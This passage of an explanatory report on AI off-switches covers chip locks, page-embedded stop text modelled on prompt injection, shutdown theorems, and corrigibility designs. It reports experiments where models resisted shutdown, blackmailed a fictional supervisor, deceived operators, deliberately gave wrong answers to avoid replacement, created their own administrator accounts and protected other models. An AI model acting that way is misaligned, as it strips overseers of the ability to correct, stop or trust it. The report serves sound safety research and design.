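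**Lead time.** Nobody has built the chip Petrie describes. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. Suppose this continued, every new chip had a lock, and all the old chips kept working. After two and a half years, chips without a lock would provide only an eighth of the total computing power, but that would still equal the entire stock on the day locks were introduced. O'Gara and colleagues therefore see more promise in methods that can be added to existing chips. An earlier proposal by Petrie does this with firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, but it is easier to defeat by physical tampering.

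The chip lock seems best suited to countering theft and smuggling and enforcing international agreements, where a delay of days may be acceptable and the chip's owner may be the attacker. In an emergency at a company that is willing to stop, revoking keys and ending processes is much faster and affects fewer people.

### Stopping an agent through what it reads

A website's operator usually controls none of the six places in the table, but does control the pages a visiting agent reads. An *external switch* is text on such a page meant to make the agent stop. It uses the same weakness as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read.

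In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built a test called KILLBENCH to measure how well this works. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal data or looking for weaknesses in a website. They tested four kinds of agent, including one told to ignore any stop signal on a page and one built on a model stripped of its safety training. They put the stopping text on the second page each agent visited and counted how many agents halted immediately. They also ran 250 legitimate tasks to see how often the same text disrupted harmless agents.

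| Text on the page | Malicious agents that halted at once | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| AutoGuard, a text chosen by automated search to make agents judge their task illegitimate | 47% | 22% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 23% | 1.6% |
| String of characters optimised against a small model | 4% | 48% |

The middle column shows the average result across models and kinds of agent, excluding agents that refused before they saw the text. The last column shows results for GPT-5.2 only.

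Results varied widely around the averages. In its best case, AutoGuard halted 98 per cent of agents, which used Grok-4.3 and could see images of the pages. It halted only 16 per cent of agents instructed to ignore stop signals. The researchers ran each combination once, and newer models may respond differently.

Even the best of these texts wouldn't be enough as the only off-switch, because on average about half of the malicious agents didn't stop immediately. Real results would probably be worse, because the test made sure that the agent saw the text. An agent on the open web might never visit the page with the text, or might drop it before its model reads it.

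False stops are an even bigger problem on an ordinary website. Suppose one visiting agent in 1,000 is malicious and all the agents behave like the GPT-5.2 agents in the test. AutoGuard would disrupt about 1,100 legitimate tasks for each malicious agent it halted. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only where an agent could do serious harm, such as on payment or bulk data export pages. This would reduce false stops, though agents with a good reason to make a payment would still encounter the text.

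An external switch also works only if the agent obeys it. Developers are trying to make agents ignore instructions hidden in web pages, because attackers use them, and if they succeed, they will probably weaken this kind of switch too. Hugging Face's cuts didn't depend on the agent's obedience, because an agent can't use a revoked key.

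## Whether an AI system will resist being switched off

Revoking an agent's keys works only if the agent can't interfere with the service that revokes them. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least 2008 that capable agents will tend to resist shutdown, and researchers now test this on real models.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Suppose the online shop's agent's only goal is to keep items in stock. It can't order anything while it is off, so staying on helps it reach that goal. The same is true of an agent trying to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". By this argument, known as *instrumental convergence*, staying on is useful for nearly every goal, so an agent can have a reason to stay on without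 fearing death.

Conitzer points out that if a company relies on an automatic trigger to monitor a model's abilities and shut it down once they become dangerous, the model may by then be able to prevent the shutdown. The company therefore has to put the off-switch out of the model's reach before it has any evidence that this is necessary.

The argument also has mathematical versions. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Turner and colleagues that under most *reward functions* (the scoring rules that a learning agent tries to maximise), the best long-run policy avoids a permanent shutdown. Perez cites a result by Orseau and Armstrong that an agent can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them.

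### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which preferences would lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button. In his model, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The agent's choice changes only the probability that the button is pressed.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the agent puts a value of V_on on the future in which it stays on and V_off on the future in which it shuts down. The expected value of a choice is then:

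Expected value = V_on − p(V_on − V_off)

If the agent values staying on (V_on) more than shutting down (V_off), it does best by making p, the probability that the button is pressed, as small as it can, and if it values shutting down more, by making p as large as it can. Unless the two values are exactly equal, it has a reason to interfere with the button. For example, if V_on is 10 and V_off is 4, the expected value is 7 when the agent leaves the button alone at p = 0.5, 9.4 when it lowers p to 0.1, and 4.6 when it raises p to 0.9.

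Thornley's first theorem reaches the same result without assuming that the agent assigns numbers to outcomes. It needs six conditions, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In plain words:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.
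4. It doesn't mind if somebody replaces part of a gamble with something it values equally.
5. It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes that into account now.
6. It cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the off-switch from being pressed if it prefers the future in which it stays on, and to cause a press if it prefers the future in which it shuts down. Preventing a press is a failure on demand, and causing one is a spurious stop.

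An agent with no preference either way would leave the button alone, but the second theorem shows that such agents are hard to build. It assumes that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. Suppose the shop's agent can fill zero to five orders in a day, and either shuts down at noon or runs until evening. It prefers more orders to fewer on days of the same length. If it values a short day with three orders exactly as much as a long day with four, it must prefer a long day with five to that short day. Each short day can therefore tie with at most one long day, so the agent can be neutral about at most six of the 36 pairs of a short day and a long day.

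Interfering with a button usually takes effort, which might deter an agent. The third theorem addresses this. Suppose the agent would give up 10 orders today to fill 30 more tomorrow, and is indifferent between being off tomorrow and filling no orders. If a shutdown tonight would stop it from filling those 30 orders, it will give up 10 orders today to prevent the shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more. Perez notes that patience and the ability to tell better outcomes from worse ones make an agent useful but also strengthen its incentive to interfere. Thornley's own remedy is to train agents that have no preference between futures of different lengths.

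### Does this lead to catastrophe?

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but he asks whether they show it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He thinks each argument needs further assumptions to show this.

The argument from instrumental convergence applies to one goal at a time, but an agent can have several. If the shop's agent also cares about its owner's wishes, resisting shutdown serves one goal and harms another, so what the agent does depends on how much weight it gives each. A catastrophe would also make many goals harder to achieve. For example, an agent that wants to keep a shop in stock has little to gain if the shop's customers die out.

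Thornley's model also leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the ground but drops it when told to. A request also gives the agent information, because people who urgently want it to stop have probably noticed a danger. An agent that cares about the danger will then expect worse results from staying on. It may also dislike disobedience in itself, which would violate the sixth condition.

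Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár about agents in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training determines how an agent behaves in the situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with the training is equally likely to govern its behaviour in new ones. For each reward function that favours shutting down, they can construct many that don't, so the agent will probably resist. Thorstad finds the second assumption implausible because today's models apply what they learn in training to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

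One reply is that the dog example assumes a well-trained dog. People need an off-switch most when training has gone wrong, and a request won't persuade an agent that gives little weight to their wishes. Thorstad accepts that assuming the agent gives their wishes so little weight would rescue the argument, but says that somebody has to state and defend that assumption. An agent that fails to do everything people want may still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

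Thornley has also argued against relying on a trained dislike of tampering. A capable agent could block the button, hide its behaviour, mislead or threaten the people in charge, or make copies of itself that ignore the button. If developers train against each method they can think of, they can't easily tell whether the agent has learned an aversion to tampering in general or only to those methods.

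Thorstad's objections seem stronger against predictions of extinction than against precautions with an off-switch. The shop needs to stop its agent long before anyone's survival is at stake, and with most goals the agent could still fill a warehouse with unwanted stock.

### The maths problem experiment

In the best-known experiment, published in 2025 and revised in January 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

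Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Even when told that the shutdown took priority over literally anything else, Grok 4 resisted 2 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that the instruction's position in the prompt also affected the results.

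Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the models' resistance to shutdown to conflicting instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems and had to guess whether that mattered more than allowing the shutdown. According to Thorstad, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. It stayed at zero even when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which should have increased resistance if they had a drive to survive.

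A defender of the instrumental argument can reply that this fits the argument, because a model that avoids shutdown when it has problems left to solve is treating its own operation as a means to an end. A clear instruction can outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction for every situation. Both sides may be right, since the experiment is good evidence that models will protect a task but weak evidence that they value their own survival. Either motive can make an off-switch fail on demand.

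Models may also act differently if they suspect a test. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Zhang and colleagues report that it resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the samples where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the gap may have other causes. Still, it suggests that suspecting a test can lead a model to hide resistance, as well as to resist when it otherwise wouldn't.

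### Lower rates in everyday settings

Resistance is less common in tests that resemble ordinary work. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on IMPRESS, a set of realistic scenarios with no malicious instructions. In scenarios that involved a threat of shutdown or restriction, the models took a harmful action 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent across all scenarios. The harmful action was usually something like deception or a data leak, so the 15.8 per cent figure doesn't show how often a model would block its off-switch.

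Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In some tasks, the shortcut was to tamper with shutdown or maintenance controls. The models took the shortcuts in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. When the official procedure couldn't succeed, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. An agent therefore seems most likely to interfere with a shutdown that blocks its task when it has no permitted way to finish that task.

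### When the agent can check the request

An agent that ignores a stop request may be resisting, or it may suspect that an attacker wrote the request. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) separated these possibilities by giving agents a tool for checking the request's digital signature. Each of its 63,000 tests inserted a stop request partway through a recorded programming session, and the tests covered seven recent models.

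When the tool was available, the agents failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent in conversations with real developers. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column covers runs without the tool, in which the researchers hid a false stop request in a file or query result.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with the tool | Ignored a genuine request, without it | Obeyed a hidden false request |
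|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the tool, the models that most readily obeyed genuine shutdown requests also tended to obey false ones. A signature check is one of the few additions that could reduce both failures on demand and spurious stops.

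Some agents resisted even after confirming that the request was genuine. In the developer conversations, these cases made up 61 per cent of the failures and a little under 1 per cent of all tests. Some agents said they wanted to finish their work first. When told that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

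Clear requests help a great deal, as Thorstad expected, but they don't guarantee obedience. A model that complies on one kind of work can also comply less on another. Qwen ignored 0.9 per cent of verifiable requests on one set of programming tasks and 11.7 per cent on the other. None of the tests involved a catastrophe, so Thorstad's main question remains open.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did far better here than GPT-5 and Grok 4 did in the maths experiment. Training may have improved, but the tests are too different to show by how much. In this test, the newer models were told explicitly how to stop and had no opportunity to tamper with the shutdown mechanism. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a request to stop would also have counted as fully compliant.

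### When the agent has to carry out the decision

Zhang and colleagues found much more resistance when they gave agents a decision about themselves, such as whether to shut down, hand work to a replacement or report their own faults. Across 15 models and 142 scenarios, the agents argued, stalled, deceived or interfered in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs, and in 70 per cent of those cases their employer didn't get the outcome it needed. Most of the scenarios put agents under heavy pressure, so the 26.4 per cent figure doesn't show how often agents would resist in ordinary use.

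The rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, had one of the lowest. Haiku often handed the decision back to the human. The researchers counted this as delay, although it can be reasonable. A company can't assume that a new model will behave like the one it replaces, even if the same developer made both.

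The models' suspicion that they were being tested explains little of this resistance. The researchers could read the reasoning of three models, and two of them described almost every run as a test but still resisted. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of resistance only from 68 to 60 per cent.

The agents' motives seem to have been mixed. In one scenario, a coding agent that was asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In other scenarios, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, compared with 5 per cent when it would not.

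Several of the findings are useful for designing a stop:

- **Restriction instead of deletion.** When the agent faced restriction rather than permanent deletion, the share of runs in which it resisted and blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. This is another reason to pause an agent first and leave any deletion for later.
- **A stop that needs nothing from the agent.** When the agent had to take the step itself, 82 per cent of the cases of resistance blocked the outcome. When the step would happen unless the agent interfered, fewer than half did.
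- **Access.** Agents resisted most often, in 69 per cent of runs, when asked to give up access or computing power. The shop should revoke its agent's keys without asking the agent to surrender them.
- **Confirmation.** In 35 per cent of the cases of resistance, the agent promised to take the step and never did. In another 9 per cent, it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't. Staff need to check the old keys themselves.

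Agents may also protect one another. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human behaviour or be generally averse to harming other agents. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often interfered directly when asked to shut down a related agent. These findings are another reason not to let an AI supervisor veto a stop.

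### What a designer may assume

Most current models will probably stop when they receive a clear, verifiable request. A designer can use this to make a stop tidier, for example by giving the shop's agent a minute to finish a database update. But the stop shouldn't depend on the model complying, because even a 1 per cent refusal rate is high for a safety system, and the rate can change with the model, the task or the wording of the request.

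An agent that usually complies with shutdown requests is much safer if it can't tamper with the backup. As an illustration, suppose that the agent ignores 3.6 per cent of requests, the average on Terminal-Bench 2, and that the service that revokes its keys has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. If the agent can't reach that service, the request and the service both fail about once in 2,800 emergencies. If it can reach the service, and disables it half the times it ignores a request, both fail about once in 55.

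An agent's account should therefore have no permission to use or change these parts:

| Part | What an agent with access could do |
|---|---|
| Service that revokes keys, and its administrator accounts | Keep its own keys valid or issue new ones |
| Secret key that signs heartbeats | Renew its own permission to run |
| Monitor's settings and logs | Prevent an alarm or hide the reason for one |
| Bypass controls | Switch off a trigger and leave the rest looking normal |
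| Restart controls | Start itself again after a stop |

Restricting an account isn't enough if the agent can find another way in, as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026 when they created their own administrator accounts. Perez concludes that the outer layers must work without the agent's cooperation, because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent.

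## Designing an AI system that leaves its off-switch alone

Keeping an off-switch out of an agent's reach protects the switch only until the agent finds a way to reach it, so it would help if the agent also had no reason to try. Researchers use the term *corrigibility* for the disposition to accept correction or shutdown and not to interfere with the means of either. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea. In Thorstad's summary of the paper's requirements, a corrigible system lets its programmers change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and stays correctable as it develops.

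Soares and colleagues found no design that met all of these requirements. Researchers have since proposed several more designs, and six of the main ones differ mostly in the assumptions they rely on about the trigger. Some work only if every press of the button is well judged, while others work only if somebody else keeps the button working. The values in the examples are illustrative, and 10 represents a good day's work by the shop's agent.

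### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it was turning against people. The threat doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI can try to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed instead to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

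Soares and colleagues developed this into a rule for an off-switch. The agent has one set of values for normal work and another for shutting down, and pressing the button switches it from the first to the second. The designer then adds enough value to shutting down to make up for what the agent would lose from a press. If normal work is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 1, the designer adds 9 to the shutdown. The agent then expects 10 whatever the chance of a press, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing one.

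The bonus has to change with how much the agent expects its work to be worth. If the bonus were fixed at 9, then on a busy day worth 12 the agent would gain 2 by blocking the button. On a slow day worth 6, a shutdown would be worth 4 more than working, so the agent would have a reason to get itself switched off.

Even with the right amount of compensation, the agent won't maintain the switch or prepare for a shutdown. If repairing a broken button lowers its utility by 0.1, the agent ends up with 9.9 instead of 10. If saving its logs uses up 0.1 but makes a shutdown worth 2 instead of 1, the compensation falls from 9 to 8, which cancels the gain and leaves the agent 0.1 worse off. The agent might also break the switch by accident, for example if it gains 0.1 by deleting a program that the button needs. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch among the aims of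 this research, and the simple version doesn't achieve this.

One reply is that nobody expects a conveyor to maintain its own stop button. Indifference may be enough if people test and repair the switch and the agent's ordinary work can't damage it. People don't have to judge every press correctly, because the agent is as indifferent to a mistaken press as to a justified one.

### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

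The compensation rule suits an agent that plans with known values, but many agents learn by trial and error, and every interruption changes what they experience.

Suppose a delivery robot scores 6 for a job inside the warehouse and 10 for a job across the yard. On half of its trips across the yard, staff drive it back inside by remote control because a van is reversing, and it scores 0. A robot that averages its past scores will value the yard at 5 and stay indoors. It might also discover that the yard is worth 10 if it disables the remote control.

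Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked which learning methods avoid this. Two common ones differ in how they estimate the value of entering the yard:

- *Sarsa* uses the action that the robot takes next, even if staff forced it. Its estimate is therefore 5.
- *Q-learning* uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it. Its estimate stays at 10, because finishing the delivery was still possible.

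Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change, which is to learn from the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had intervened. They also showed that even an idealised learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be safely interruptible.

The drawback is that the robot learns nothing from being stopped. If the yard is dangerous, a Q-learning robot will set out across it again every morning. That is acceptable if the interruption is only an emergency measure and the designers correct the robot's scores separately, for example by subtracting points for driving near vans.

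The result also covers only the bias that interruptions introduce into learning. A robot that understands what the remote control does could still plan to disable it. Developers usually train large language models with other algorithms, so the proof for Q-learning doesn't automatically extend to them.

A trigger that sometimes fires by mistake does little harm here, but one that fires constantly does. If staff stopped the robot on every trip, it would never learn the value of completing a delivery across the yard. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantees therefore depend on limiting how often interruptions occur.

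### An agent that is unsure what people want

An agent could treat a press of its off-switch as information instead of ignoring it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the off-switch.

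Suppose the act is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs allows the good act and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 5. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of waiting is:

½ × 10(1 − e) − ½ × 8e = 5 − 9e

The agent therefore waits only if e is below 4/9. At an error rate of one half, the agent learns nothing from a press, and waiting is worth only 0.5.

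A confident agent tolerates much less error:

| Agent's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Highest error rate at which it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the agent never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, however confident the agent is. They assumed that less rational people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows an act worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 4, the person allows the good act 92 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent, and waiting is worth about 4.1.

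Their example of an agent that shouldn't wait is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear objective, and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving, so giving the toddler an off-switch would be irresponsible.

A designer could make the agent less confident than its evidence warrants, but the agent would then be worse at choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of performance grows with the number of actions available. For the same willingness to wait, an agent choosing among thousands of products to order would therefore lose more performance than one making a single yes-or-no decision.

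### Doubts about the off-switch game

The model leaves out some ways for an agent to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether to act. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons an agent might not wait. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer.

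The way developers collect training data can add to the problem. They often show people two answers from a model and require them to pick the better one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that some pairs aren't comparable. Someone who must choose between a cheaper delivery and a faster one may pick the cheaper one on Monday and the faster one on Tuesday. The agent interprets this inconsistency as error, which gives it less reason to wait for that person's decisions. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare the two.

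The same researchers criticise an earlier generalisation of the game, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), for treating an irrational person as one who always picks the worse option. Real people are right much of the time, which makes it worthwhile for the AI system to wait for their decision.

### When the agent and the person know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the agent does not always wait, even when the person is perfectly rational.

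In one example, a person asks an agent to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows whether its code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks before running the code, the person can't tell whether the code is older or newer. The person then does best to say no on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it averages +2. This policy averages 1 over all four cases. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, because a wrong decision about older code does little harm and the person knows that any question is about newer code.

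Giving the person more information can make the agent ask less. In another variant of the game, the operating system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Code of type A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on these systems, and type B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the agent to ask every time, which earns 1 on average. If the person can see the whole number, asking every time earns 7/6, but the agent does better by running type A without asking and asking only about type B, which earns 4/3.

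Better communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which letting the agent send one additional kind of message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. If the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, always asking is among the best policies. If the person can instead tell the agent everything, the agent never needs to ask.

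In these games, the agent skips the question because this helps the person, and more information or communication never worsens the best result the pair can achieve. This is reassuring only if the agent's values are right, but people want an off-switch mainly for cases where they are wrong. Giving staff a better dashboard may not make the agent consult them more often.

If a person doesn't consider what a question reveals, extra information can lower the pair's payoff, so the agent could have a reason to keep the person less informed. All these results assume that there is only one decision and that asking carries no penalty.

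### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley proved that an agent will usually care whether its button is pressed if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or values them equally. He proposes dropping that assumption.

Suppose the shop's agent has no preference between a short day with three orders and a long day with four. If this is a *preferential gap* and not a tie, the agent still has no preference when the long day gains a fifth order. People can have similar gaps between two very different careers, where a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't make them prefer it. Thornley wants the agent to have a gap between any two futures in which shutdown comes at different times, while still preferring more orders to fewer when the times are the same.

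He adds a rule called *timestep dominance*. The agent prefers one option to another if the first does at least as well for every possible time of shutdown and better for at least one. It works like this over two days:

| | Shutdown after day one | Shutdown after day two | Chance of shutdown after day one | Average orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 order | 3 orders | 90% | 1.2 |
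| Spend day one blocking the button | 0 orders | 2 orders | 10% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of orders would block the button, but one that follows Thornley's rule would leave it alone, because doing so earns one more order no matter when the shutdown comes.

To train such an agent, Thornley proposes reducing its reward when it repeatedly chooses futures of the same length. Suppose an agent faces the same choice twice without remembering the first time. It earns 1 for doing the best possible work in either a short run or a long one, but only half as much if it chooses the same length again. Always choosing the long run earns 1.5 in total. Choosing at random with equal odds earns 1.75 on average, so the agent learns to mix the lengths and to work well in both. Thornley and colleagues used a similar reward to train simple agents that moved around small grids, and the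 agents learned to do both. Those agents had little opportunity for elaborate resistance, so the experiments are stronger evidence about whether developers can train the preference than about whether it would restrain a capable agent.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises an objection called *trammelling*, in which an agent trades across its preferential gaps until it behaves as if it had none. Suppose the shop has 50 slow days with 3 orders each and 50 busy days with 8, and staff would press the button on 10 of each. The agent could block the 10 presses on busy days (failures on demand) and cause 10 extra ones on slow days (spurious stops). The total would still be 20 presses, but the agent would fill 490 orders instead of 440.

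In the discussion under that post, Thornley replied that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. Resisting shutdown takes time and computing power away from the agent's work. If resisting leaves the agent worse off whenever shutdown comes, timestep dominance already rules it out. Thornley also assumes that the agent never treats any shutdown time as impossible.

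The rule's weak point is its assumption that resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. An agent might take over an administrator account to place orders faster, and the same account might let it ignore a stop command. The agent would then do better with the account no matter when shutdown came, so the rule would favour taking it. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the switch's controls separate from anything useful for the agent's work.

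Timestep dominance can also make an agent less useful. Suppose the agent could give up 10 orders today to fill 30 more tomorrow. This trade is worse if the agent shuts down tonight and better if it doesn't, so timestep dominance does not rank the two options, and the agent needs a further rule to make sensible investments. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high *safety tax*, or reduction in a model's performance.

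Like the indifferent agent, Thornley's agent doesn't need the button presses to be well judged, but it won't give up an order to repair the button, because that would leave it one order worse off no matter when it is shut down.

### An agent that wants to be shut down

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from it by blocking shutdown until it has finished its tasks. If they are worried about hacking, they can keep the shutdown button in a safe that opens only if its codes are cracked. An AI that learned to hack would then open the safe and shut itself down.

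Conitzer makes shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one, and adds two nested sandboxes. The designers make the inner sandbox just weak enough for an AI with any worrying ability to escape, and the outer one as strong as they can. A simple, fast shutdown button sits between the two. For example, the designers could publish a web page and shut the AI down as soon as anybody visits it. An AI that gained free access to the web, or learned to talk people into doing things for it, could get the page visited. The button acts as a tripwire for such abilities, and because shutdown is the AI's primary goal, the AI has no reason to hide them from its monitors.

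The AI might not stop promptly. Suppose a shutdown is worth 100 points and a day's work is worth 10. An AI that finds the button in the morning can get 110 by working until evening and then pressing it. If the value of a shutdown falls by 20 for each day of delay, waiting gets the AI only 90, so it stops at once. Conitzer warns that designers may not be able to specify an AI's goals this precisely. If earlier training has taught it to complete every task, it may postpone the shutdown anyway and make large changes to the world in the meantime.

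Soares and colleagues worried that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the result would only be a shutdown, after which people could start again with another AI. This seems too optimistic if the easiest way to get switched off is to do something alarming. The shop's agent could order 10,000 kettles to get itself shut down, and the shop would still have to deal with them afterwards.

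Other failures depend on exactly what the AI learns to want:

- **The button instead of the shutdown.** The AI may disable the mechanism behind the button so that it can keep pressing it.
- **Any shutdown at all.** It may choose a destructive way to end its own operation.
- **A temporary shutdown.** It may first set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off.
- **Certainty.** It may try to disempower people before its first attempt, in case they would stop it from trying again. Goldstein and Robinson think a simple, immediate attempt would usually look more reliable to the AI, since people might defeat the larger plan.

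One advantage of giving an AI the goal of being shut down is that it can't keep checking that it has succeeded, as an AI told to make a thousand paperclips might, because success ends its activity. Goldstein and Robinson also expect this goal to be easier to train than indifference to shutdown, which needs exact weights.

The owners may also misuse the design. After each unwanted shutdown, they will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, until a dangerous ability no longer lets it reach the button. Conitzer also describes an AI that works well for years while people come to depend on it, and then finally finds a way to shut itself down, which would be a spurious stop with severe consequences.

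The trigger in this proposal must meet two demanding requirements. The button must work, and any dangerous ability must let the AI reach the button more easily than it can cause any harm. If a capable AI escapes the inner sandbox and finds the button broken, its goal is still to shut down, and it will look for another way to do so.

### Putting the stop command above everything else

The simplest instruction would be to obey a stop command whatever else is at stake. Benavoli and colleagues show why a large bonus for obedience doesn't guarantee this. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, an agent that can finish eleven tasks by ignoring the command will ignore it. A bigger bonus only raises the number of tasks required. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 4, so the agent would no longer have a reason to prefer good work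 to bad.

One proposed alternative is a two-part score in which the second part counts only to break ties in the first, just as silver medals do in an Olympic table that ranks countries by gold medals.

| Command | What the agent does | Obedience | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Shuts down | 1 | 0 |
| Stop | Keeps running and finishes eleven tasks | 0 | 110 |
| None | Fills three orders | 1 | 3 |
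| None | Fills four orders | 1 | 4 |
| None | Shuts down | 0 | 0 |

The agent obeys in both directions and still prefers four orders to three. Mathematicians call such a ranking *lexicographic*.

The rule for when to shut down is hard to learn from examples because whether shutting down is good depends on whether a stop command is in force. If the training data doesn't record this, the agent will learn whichever choice was more common and then always seek shutdown or always avoid it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the obedience part and training only the part that assigns value to work.

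Their model assumes that people make mistakes about the value of work but not about the stop command, because the command is so simple. That assumption is hard to meet with a real trigger, as the impostor who got an agent to shut itself down showed. An agent with this ranking would obey a false command whatever the consequences. Benavoli and colleagues reply that the agent's surroundings must make stopping safe, as when a qualified pilot takes over after an aircraft's autopilot switches off. This reduces the harm from a false stop but doesn't make one less likely.

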